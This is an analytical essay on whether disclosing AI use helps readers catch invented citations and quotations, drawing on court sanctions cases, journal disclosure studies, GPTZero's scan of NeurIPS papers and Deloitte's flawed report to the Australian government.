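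He put the results into a declaration that Wilson swore under penalty of perjury, and relied on it in his brief. The declaration presented 11 statements about her old job as word-for-word quotations, but none of the quotations existed. The real job descriptions were in the same appendix, starting 14 pages after the declaration ended. The brief had no AI disclosure on its first page, so under the district's rule he had certified that he had used no AI.

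KIPP's lawyers found the mistake without any label to alert them, and told the judge in their reply that none of the quoted language existed. Wilson's lawyer admitted using ChatGPT only after that, in a notice that listed the errors. Judge Ed Kinkeade gave him some credit for the detail in the notice, but ordered him to pay KIPP's legal costs for the reply and take two hours of courses on AI. The judge did not punish Wilson, and let her file a new response without the AI material.

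Kinkeade found that the lawyer had broken both the disclosure rule and Rule 11, but he based the sanction on the false facts and the Rule 11 violation. The disclosure rule therefore added little after the filing. It might have helped before the filing if writing the heading had reminded the lawyer to turn 14 pages and compare the quotations. A disclosure would probably have made less difference to KIPP's lawyers, who already had good reason to compare claims about their client's job descriptions with the originals.

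### Supervision in England and in judges' chambers

Wilson's lawyer used the chatbot himself, but the person who signs a document often did not write it. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in London heard two cases together. In one, a barrister acting against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist, and the council's lawyers noticed. In the other, 18 of 45 citations were to non-existent cases, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research.

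The judges held that guidance on AI was not enough by itself and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it, but they did not require a certificate. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since consulted on how to regulate the use of AI in preparing court documents, including whether lawyers should have to declare it.

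Judges have had the same problem with their own staff. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Nobody had told the lawyers that AI was used. They found the errors because they read the orders closely and knew the cases.

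### What a count of detected cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 1,545 on 4 June 2026. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company. It grew by about four cases a day between the first two counts and about five a day between the last two.

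*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, usually false citations, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. A false citation appears there only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If an opponent notices a false case and the lawyer quietly corrects the brief, the database may never include it. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

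The count of 2,184 cases can't show how many more filings contain invented material. If courts write about every such filing that readers notice, the total would be about 4,400 if readers notice half of them and nearly 44,000 if they notice one in twenty. The steady growth in cases is equally hard to interpret, because more lawyers may be using AI or judges may have learned to look up citations.

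Even specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in research by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library. With errors this common, the couple of thousand cases found worldwide might mean that lawyers catch most errors before filing, or that judges and opponents miss most of them afterwards.

Lawyers in listed cases don't always lose. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A judge who treated invented citations as proof of a bad case would sometimes reach the wrong result. Gould feared the same outcome for honest lawyers who disclosed AI use.

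The database also does not show whether certificates work. Courts tend to adopt or tighten rules after bad filings arrive, so a court with a strict rule may have more cases than one without. The Eastern District of Texas already had a warning about AI in its local rules when it announced a revision for December 2025. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* quotes the court as seeing "an increasing number of filings" with AI content that nobody had properly verified. The warning evidently did not stop these filings, but there might have been more without it.

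### Whether a certificate leads anyone to check

Certificates could improve checking in two ways, by reminding the author to verify the text and by alerting readers. The reminder comes at a useful time, just before filing, and is about a specific danger. It probably helps people without lawyers most, because many will never have heard of Rule 11 and, as the Federal Court of Canada points out, they don't have lawyers' professional duties.

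A certificate's reminder to check AI text was more useful to lawyers in 2023 than it is now. Kinkeade wrote in *Wilson* that the pitfalls of AI were already well established, and the judge in AFP's story said that ignorance of them "is no longer an excuse". A lawyer who files unchecked AI text in 2026 has usually heard the warning and ignored it. In Skitka's flight simulator study, putting the word "Verify" on every instruction did not reduce errors. A certificate may work better because it carries penalties that the simulator did not, but a lawyer can still sign one in a second without spending the afternoon it takes to look up thirty cases.

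Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, sees no convincing reason for a declaration when a human has properly verified the content. That is right, but the reader can't know whether a human did. Crampton wanted the other side to look at each citation more carefully "instead of just assuming" that a case exists because a lawyer cites it. Diner said a declaration would also let judges and their clerks check, though he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

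These statements describe what the judges want to happen. Neither gives an example of a declaration that led somebody to find an error, and four or five declarations give the court almost nothing to compare. Starr's certificate doesn't allow a comparison either, because everyone in his court signs the same words. The Northern District of Texas probably has both disclosed and undisclosed AI briefs, but the lawyers who disclose may also be the ones who check their work. A cleaner test would give law clerks identical mock briefs containing a few invented cases, attach a declaration to only some of the briefs, and count how many invented cases each group found.

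Courts can also make checking easier without asking about AI. According to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, the Provincial Court of British Columbia tells people to include links to the cases they cite, and the Quebec Court of Appeal encourages links because they reduce the risk of citing invented sources. A link lets the reader check the claim directly. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, Pelaikan, that lawyers can run before filing, and a court could run something similar on every brief it receives.

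Such checks work best at catching cases that do not exist. Someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument, as with the third citation in *Hussein*. Searching a legal database would not have exposed the quotations in *Wilson*, because they supposedly came from an employer's job descriptions.

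## Research papers with mandatory AI statements

Unlike a court filing, a research paper has no opposing lawyer to check its references. But journals have been much more willing than judges to ask about AI use, and most leading journals now require authors to declare it.

### What authors have to declare

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that AI could not be an author and that researchers had to declare using it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure, which would raise the share from 70%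 to about 85%.

The Journal of Clinical Investigation now requires an AI statement in every manuscript it publishes, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Authors must make clear "what tasks were performed and which AI tools were used", and the editors say there should be no penalty for using these tools. An author who wants to hide AI use would therefore have to write something false. The publisher BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use at submission since April 2024, according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues).

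The rules are less clear about language editing, one of the most common uses of AI. For its 2026 annual meeting, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) let authors revise or translate their own abstracts with AI and required a disclosure in the abstract only if the AI produced new material, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. Alex Glynn, whom Shelby Bradford interviewed for The Scientist, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. His concern is reasonable, since a model that smooths a paragraph may also change a claim in it. But if authors had to declare even punctuation fixes, nearly all of them would need to disclose AI use, and referees would learn very little from the disclosures.

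NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences, also treat an invented reference as grounds for rejecting a paper, according to Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. This rule doesn't depend on authors being honest about using AI, but somebody has to look up the references.

### How many authors declare it

The 13 medical journals of the JAMA Network have asked authors about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) between September 2023 and May 2025. The share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period. Half of the declared use was for language and editing, and only 8.2% was for generating or drafting content.

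Surveys suggest that many more researchers use AI than disclose it. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics, 28% of whom said they had used AI to edit their papers. About 8% had used it to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other articles for their own. The share of manuscripts involving AI could well be lower, because someone who has used it once doesn't necessarily use it for every paper.

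Disclosure seems to be rarer still in published papers. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 whose authors disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, roughly a tenth of the latest JAMA figure. Authors may be more likely to disclose AI use when they have to answer a direct question on a form. He and Bu may also have missed some statements. They describe the 76 disclosures as being in the methods or acknowledgements, but the second most common place journals ask for one is a separate section just before the references.

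Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, this is roughly what you would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. (It is weak evidence, because 76 is a small number and a journal with a policy in 2025 may not have had one when it published the paper.)

He and Bu's own AI statement is unusually detailed. They disclose that language models sorted the journal policies into categories and that people settled the cases where two models disagreed, so a referee knows to check a sample of the classifications. They also disclose that AI polished some of the language, which gives a referee nothing in particular to check. The statement names "Claude 3.8 Sonnet", apparently by mistake, since Anthropic does not seem to have released that version.

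### Estimating undeclared use

He and Bu estimated the total amount of AI use from authors' choice of adjectives. Language models use some adjectives much more often than people do, so the frequency of each adjective in a large group of abstracts should be a mixture of the human and AI frequencies:

$$f_{\text{observed}} = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,f_{\text{AI}}$$

Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 6% of AI ones. If it appears in 2% of this year's abstracts, then α, the AI share, is 20%. He and Bu chose the α that best fitted all the adjectives together. They report that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure in early 2025, which implies an α of about 17%.

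This method can't identify which papers involved AI, so it has no error rate for individual papers. The estimate for the whole group can still be wrong. If authors have picked up adjectives common in AI text by reading it, and this accounts for 5 of the 17 percentage points, the ratio falls to about 28 to 1. If half of all AI use goes undetected because authors delete the telltale words, the ratio rises to about 80 to 1. He and Bu got similar trends from three other methods, but two of those also relied on word frequencies and could have the same error.

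In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale measured false positives directly. They ran text submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024 through a detector that scores each text separately. Their published abstract does not name the detector. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they could treat anything flagged in earlier manuscripts as a false positive.

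| Text | Flagged in 2021 to September 2022 | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% (40 of 18,467) | 23% (2,749 of 11,959) |
| Methods sections | 0.07% (13 of 18,303) | 10% (1,209 of 11,875) |
| Referees' comments | 0.03% (4 of 12,908) | 4.8% (348 of 7,211) |

If $p$ is the share of abstracts flagged, $f$ the false positive rate and $s$ the share of AI abstracts that the detector catches, the true share of AI abstracts is

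$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

The detector flagged 23% of abstracts, and its false positive rate is 0.22%. If it catches every AI abstract, the true share of AI abstracts is 23%. If it catches 80% of them, the true share is 29%, and if it catches half, 46%. Evanko and Di Natale's abstract doesn't include the detection rate, so 23% is better read as a minimum.

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate overall AI use but not accurate enough to justify accusing individual authors. At the old false-positive rate, about 20 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be errors. If human writing has since become more like the models' and the rate is now 2%, the estimate of AI use would fall only from 23% to 21%, but the detector would have wrongly flagged about 190 abstracts.

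The published AACR results don't include what the authors declared. If they declared AI use as often as JAMA's authors, in 2.7% of manuscripts, about one in eight of those who used it disclosed it, or one in 17 if the detector missed half the cases. This comparison is rough because the journals differ and some of JAMA's declarations were about data analysis, which wouldn't show up in the wording of an abstract.

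Much of the undeclared use may not have broken any rule. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, which suggests that much of the use was translation or polishing. Neither detection method can distinguish translated or polished text from text a model wrote outright. He and Bu's 40 to 1 ratio also includes papers in journals that never asked for disclosure.

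In He and Bu's study, AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. Their title treats this as a failure, but most of the policies allow AI and only ask authors to declare it, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. The disclosure rate is better evidence that the policies aren't working.

### Invented references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, later scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. Its program searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags any it can't match. An employee then checks the flagged references, since a real but obscure document may not be online.

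Shmatko and colleagues, who work at the company, say they found hundreds of invented references. They list 100 of them, in 53 papers (they also give the number of papers as 51). One paper, on measuring how uncertain a language model is, contained 13 of the 100. At least three referees had read each paper. Some of the invented references should have been obvious to anyone who read the list, such as one by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others were harder to spot because they combined a real title with the wrong authors, or real authors with a paper they never wrote.

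GPTZero has an interest in finding a lot of these, and its report ends by recommending its own product. The company says the program catches 99 out of 100 flawed references, but says only that its false positive rate is higher. Its employees also had to judge whether a model or a person had made each mistake. One entry, whose author is given as "Why Physically-Based Rendering", looks more like a garbled database record than something a model invented. Another paper's authors have since supplied the real reference they meant to cite. Still, GPTZero published every reference it flagged, so anyone can check them, and most don't look like ordinary typing errors.

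The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that referees had been instructed in 2025 to flag hallucinations. It said that even if 1.1% of papers had false references, their content was "not necessarily invalidated", because an author might have given a model a partial description and asked it for a formatted reference. That is fair for a proof or an experiment that doesn't depend on the reference, but less reassuring when a paper relies on the missing source for a claim. Under the conference's policy, an invented reference is grounds for rejection or revocation in either case.

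The board's example also poses a problem for disclosure rules. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the papers with invented references were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. In the other half, the authors may have written the text themselves and used a model only for the reference list. Many people would consider such use too trivial to declare, or assume it counts as formatting.

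Referees could have missed these references even if they had done some checking. Suppose that a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and a referee looks up five at random. The chance of finding at least one invented reference is

$$1 - \frac{45 \times 44}{50 \times 49} \approx 19\%$$

and with three referees doing this independently it is only about 47%. Looking up all 50 would catch both, but few unpaid referees will do that for every paper.

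GPTZero's list can't show the share of invented references that referees catch, because it covers only accepted papers and so leaves out any that a referee helped to reject over a false reference. Some authors may also have added references to the final version after the review. The court database, by contrast, includes only the false citations that somebody noticed.

ICLR has made the most direct change since then. GPTZero had found 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR's 2026 conference, and three to five referees had missed each one. Tian told Goldman that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions during review. Shmatko and colleagues describe this more modestly as coordinating with the ICLR team. As in court, somebody would still have to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

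### Whether an AI statement helps referees find errors

No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors referees find in the same manuscript with and without an AI statement. Experiments on news readers and on colleagues in hypothetical workplaces measured trust, which is a poor predictor of whether a referee would look up a reference.

In the AACR study, editors were considerably more likely to reject manuscripts with AI-flagged text before sending them to referees, regardless of where the authors worked. But the study measured text that a detector flagged, not AI use that authors declared. It also compared different manuscripts, so the flagged ones may have been worse, or the editors may have recognised the style and disliked it. Mohammad Hosseini, a journal editor, told Undark that editors now "have a good nose" for obviously generated papers because they can be very incoherent.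 An editor who relies on incoherence to recognise AI use will catch the bad papers but may not realise how many good ones also involved AI.

Some journals give reasons for requiring the statement other than helping referees. Jackson and colleagues say they want to understand how authors used the tools and to be transparent with readers. A general sentence about language editing may be enough for that, but it would help a referee more to know that a model had compiled the reference list or run the statistics.

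An experiment could test whether AI statements change what referees check by planting a few invented references in a manuscript and giving each referee one of three versions: one with no statement, one with a general statement, or one saying that AI formatted the references. If 5% of referees normally notice an invented reference and the specific statement raised this to 15%, about 140 referees per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large conference with thousands of referees could easily run this. The experiment would also need planted errors unrelated to AI, in case referees who spend longer on the references spend less time on the method.

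### Referees who use AI

Journals are stricter with referees than with authors. The Journal of Clinical Investigation bans referees from using AI, mainly because unpublished manuscripts are confidential and uploading one shares it with the AI's provider. Jackson and colleagues admit that the journal can't verify what kind of model a referee uses, or how risky it is.

AACR's journals introduced a ban in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale say that detections in referees' comments then dropped by more than half, though the counts they give, from 46 to 34, show a drop of about a quarter. The number soon began rising again. By 2024 the detector was flagging 4.8% of comments, and the flagged comments tended to get slightly lower ratings.

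Few referees admit to using AI. Even at JAMA Network Open, which had the highest rate of the JAMA journals, only 0.9% of referees declared it, possibly because the guidance forbade it. But Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*, a reprint of the Undark article, cites a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which about half of some 1,600 scientists said they had used AI in peer review.

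PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of preprints (papers released before peer review), allows some AI use but wants reviewers to declare it. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, explains that PREreview introduced a new policy that October because some reviews seemed to be AI-written but had no declaration, and because some reviewers who properly declared their AI use were publishing many reviews very quickly. These fast reviewers had followed the disclosure rule, but readers still had no assurance that anyone had thought carefully about the papers.

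Under the new policy, a review with declared AI use gets an "AI-supported review" label near the top, where readers see it before they start. PREreview also keeps the review off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work. Sansing says the policy isn't meant to be punitive, but reviewers lose credit for the review if they declare AI use and keep it if they hide the use without being caught. Failing to declare AI use breaks the site's code of conduct, and staff look for signs such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time.

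PREreview lets reviewers use AI to fix the grammar of a few sentences without declaring it, because it doesn't want readers to be biased against people writing in a second language. But anyone who uses AI to clean up or translate all of their reviews has to declare it. A Brazilian scientist who forms every judgement alone and then has a chatbot correct the English throughout would get the same label, and lose the same credit, as someone who asked the chatbot what was wrong with the paper. PREreview suggests publishing the review in Portuguese instead.

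## The Deloitte report to the Australian government

A consulting report may cite as many sources as a research paper, but it usually has no referees. The client checks it, and clients often hire consultants because their own staff lack the time or expertise. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, that contained invented references and words falsely attributed to a judge. Officials later released much of the correspondence, which shows in unusual detail who knew about the AI use and who checked what.

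### What the review was for

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework suspends or cancels people's welfare payments when they miss obligations such as applying for jobs. InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe* reports that the employment department had failed to apply changes in the law, which led to incorrect penalties. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to find out whether the system worked as intended. Austaxpolicy explains that this included checking whether the rules in the system's code could be traced back to law and policy. The contract cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

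The final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), Deloitte found substantial problems and could not assure the government that the system followed the law. The Senate ordered the department to hand over the report, and the department then published it. If it had stayed unpublished, nobody outside the department and Deloitte could have checked the footnotes.

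### The false references and the invented quotation

Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He told news outlets that the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). One was a book on welfare and the rule of law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar who had never written it. Rudge knew the field well enough to suspect a title that would have looked plausible to most officials.

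The first letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the final report cited this book six times, each time with exact page numbers. The report also cited a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. A journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent these examples to the department on 22 August.

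Five days later the journalist asked about Deanna Amato's 2019 court challenge to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly billed welfare recipients for debts. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" on the government's burden of proof, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, and the orders had no such paragraphs and did not contain the quoted words. The report also used the citation for an unrelated migration case in three places where it referred to Amato's case.

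Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), which oversees government purchasing. At the end of the project, Deloitte staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks". They used the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case that the team had already prepared, and to complete and format citations from a list of sources they entered.

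Many authors would think that asking a language model to complete citations is too minor to declare, but it is risky because the model may fill a gap with a guess.

### The checks it passed

| Check | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AI tools for analysing code | Department | It assessed a proposal, including the risks, and agreed |
| Review of AI output before use | Deloitte | It corrected some errors and missed others |
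| Policy of telling clients about AI use | Deloitte | Staff did not follow it for the publishing tasks |
| Comments on the draft, 1 July 2025 | Department | An official listed 12 formatting problems |
| Acceptance of the final report | Department | It paid the last instalment |

Deloitte told the finance department that its team had been trained to review AI output against source materials and that the output had been "subject to review". Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if somebody looked at the output but did not do everything the firm required.

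When the department checked the draft, an official clicked on the links in the footnotes, found broken ones in 11 footnotes, and reported them to Deloitte as formatting issues. Some only had a stray space in the address. The invented book and article had no links, so this check could not have exposed them. The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to comment, although officials may have read earlier drafts.

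After the journalist's enquiry, officials checked the references one by one. Their spreadsheet has about 140 entries for the final report. They marked roughly a third for review and failed to find just over 20 of the sources. Some of the other problems were trivial, such as a misspelled name.

Even this check was inconsistent. The report gave the wrong number for the same Ombudsman's report five times, and the officials flagged only three of these citations. They also passed a reference whose web address ended in repeated site names joined by plus signs and numbers, which looks like text copied from a chatbot's list of sources.

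### What Deloitte told its client

Deloitte did not mention AI when it wrote to the employment department on 22 August or in the statement it drafted for the press. It told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. In the press statement it went further, claiming that the content of each article cited was accurate and that "a few titles" did not match their sources.

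On 2 September, Deloitte told the finance department that AI had caused errors, and said it had already told the employment department. In a second set of released letters, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replied that Deloitte had "at no point" done so. Deloitte withdrew its claim to have told the department on 12 September, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

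The employment department asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. It cited the report's quality and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The failure to disclose therefore helped cost the firm money, though the letter has no breakdown of the repayment by reason.

The methodology in the first version of the report did not mention any AI use, even the code analysis that the department had approved. The corrected version, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and that the department licensed and hosted the tool. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the tool's purpose as dealing with "traceability and documentation gaps".

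But that tool had analysed the code. According to HRD, the corrected report did not mention the tools that had shortened the court case and completed the citations. A reader who used the disclosure to decide what to check would have looked at the code analysis and not the footnotes, where Deloitte already knew that AI had introduced errors.

The department's notice with the new version described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that officials replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

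### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. This is plausible for the findings about the IT system, because the team had examined the code and conducted interviews, and a false book title would not change what they found.

Rudge was less convinced. He told reporters that Deloitte had replaced single false references with as many as eight real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. Deloitte's first list of corrections partly supports his suspicion. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the nonexistent book with the same chapter from another book, without page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article on social security with a real article by her about the office of the Information Commissioner and an article by two other scholars.

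If Deloitte found a source only after someone noticed that the first one didn't exist, the new reference shows that Deloitte could find support for the claim, but not how it reached the claim. The department was relying on Deloitte's legal reasoning as well as its reading of the code, and the corrected footnotes don't make clear how much evidence was behind that reasoning.

### What a disclosure at delivery might have changed

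To help officials check the report, Deloitte would have needed to disclose that AI had completed the citations and shortened the summary of the Amato case on page 58. A general statement that AI had helped with the report would have left them with 237 pages to check. The statement Deloitte added in September would have told them nothing new, because they had already approved the code analysis it described.

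With that information, an official could have looked up ten references at random. If 20 of the 140 entries were impossible to find, the chance of picking at least one of them was

$$1 - \frac{120}{140} \times \frac{119}{139} \times \cdots \times \frac{111}{131} \approx 80\%$$

and the work might have taken an hour. Another official could have compared the judge's supposed words with the court's orders. Neither check required knowledge of welfare law.

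The correspondence can't show that anyone would have done this. Officials already knew Deloitte was using AI on the project, and when they found broken links three days before delivery, they treated the links as a formatting problem. A note that AI had "formatted" the citations might have seemed just as harmless. The department was also paying for expert advice and expected Deloitte to have checked its own sources.

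Deloitte's own review comes closest to testing how people check work when they know AI helped produce it. Whoever reviewed the MyAssist output presumably knew where it came from, and still missed errors. The officials' later check shows that they could examine every reference, but they did it after a journalist had told them that specific books did not exist, which is much stronger information than a disclosure that AI was used.

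Disclosure before the work began might have worked better. For the code analysis, Deloitte had submitted a proposal describing the tools, the risks and ways to reduce them, which the department could have refused or accepted with conditions. If Deloitte had asked for permission to use ChatGPT on the citations, the department could have required somebody to open every source first. When the report was delivered, the department could only accept it or delay it.

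### New terms for suppliers

Since May 2023, standard government contracts have required suppliers to notify the government of certain significant events. In its September letter, Deloitte told the finance department that it did not think the errors had a material adverse effect of the kind described in its contract. According to the Australian Greens, finance officials told the Senate that they had learned of the errors from the media.

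HRD reports that officials have since told the major consulting firms that they will have to state where they use generative AI on government contracts, and that some agencies are writing this requirement into their statements of work. HRD does not quote the wording, so it is unclear whether a firm would have to declare minor uses such as formatting citations.

The government's general purchasing rules also changed in November 2025. Officials must now consider a supplier's ethical conduct when they award contracts, according to *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for Senate hearings. A separate code of conduct makes suppliers responsible for preventing misconduct. The briefing's key points do not include a requirement to disclose AI use.

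The finance department investigated whether Deloitte had broken that code. An Australian Financial Review story reposted in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) says the investigation was still under way in December 2025. By then the department had written to every federal agency that had used Deloitte in the past year to ask about its work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. These steps are stronger incentives than the repayment, because losing future contracts would cost a large firm far more than repaying one instalment.

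Canada's employment department takes a similar approach to contract terms. It told Tech Newsday that all its contracts include conditions on how suppliers may use AI, and that it would act if Deloitte broke them (*Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors*). Unlike a disclosure, such a condition can forbid a risky task or require a particular check. But as with disclosure, the client may never find out that a supplier's staff pasted something into a chatbot.

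Deborah O'Neill, an Australian senator, went further and said buyers should ask for proof that no AI had been used. No buyer could confirm that from a finished report, and a firm that had promised not to use AI would have more reason to hide a minor use.

### Disclosure inside the firm

Staff have to tell their colleagues about AI use before the firm can disclose it to the client. The internal disclosure may be more useful than the statement to the client, because the colleague who reviews the draft has the working files.

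The AI tools changed the text near the end of Deloitte's project. A partner who had approved an earlier draft might reasonably have assumed that only the layout had changed since. If the person who ran the tools had recorded which passages went in and what came out, a reviewer could have compared the two versions without having to judge whether the text sounded right. The comparison would have shown a quotation that appeared in the short summary but not in the long one, or a book that was missing from the original source list.

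Such records would also help after a mistake. In October 2025 the finance department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". A firm that had recorded which reports had citations completed by an AI tool could recheck those reports, rather than recheck everything or rely on what its staff remember.

Employees may still keep quiet if they expect their managers to think less of them for using AI. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, told the Senate she believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. If she is right, the firm did not discipline them for using AI itself. Staff would need to trust that distinction before reporting that ChatGPT had written their footnotes, and that would be hard at a firm where a partner was leaving over the same report.
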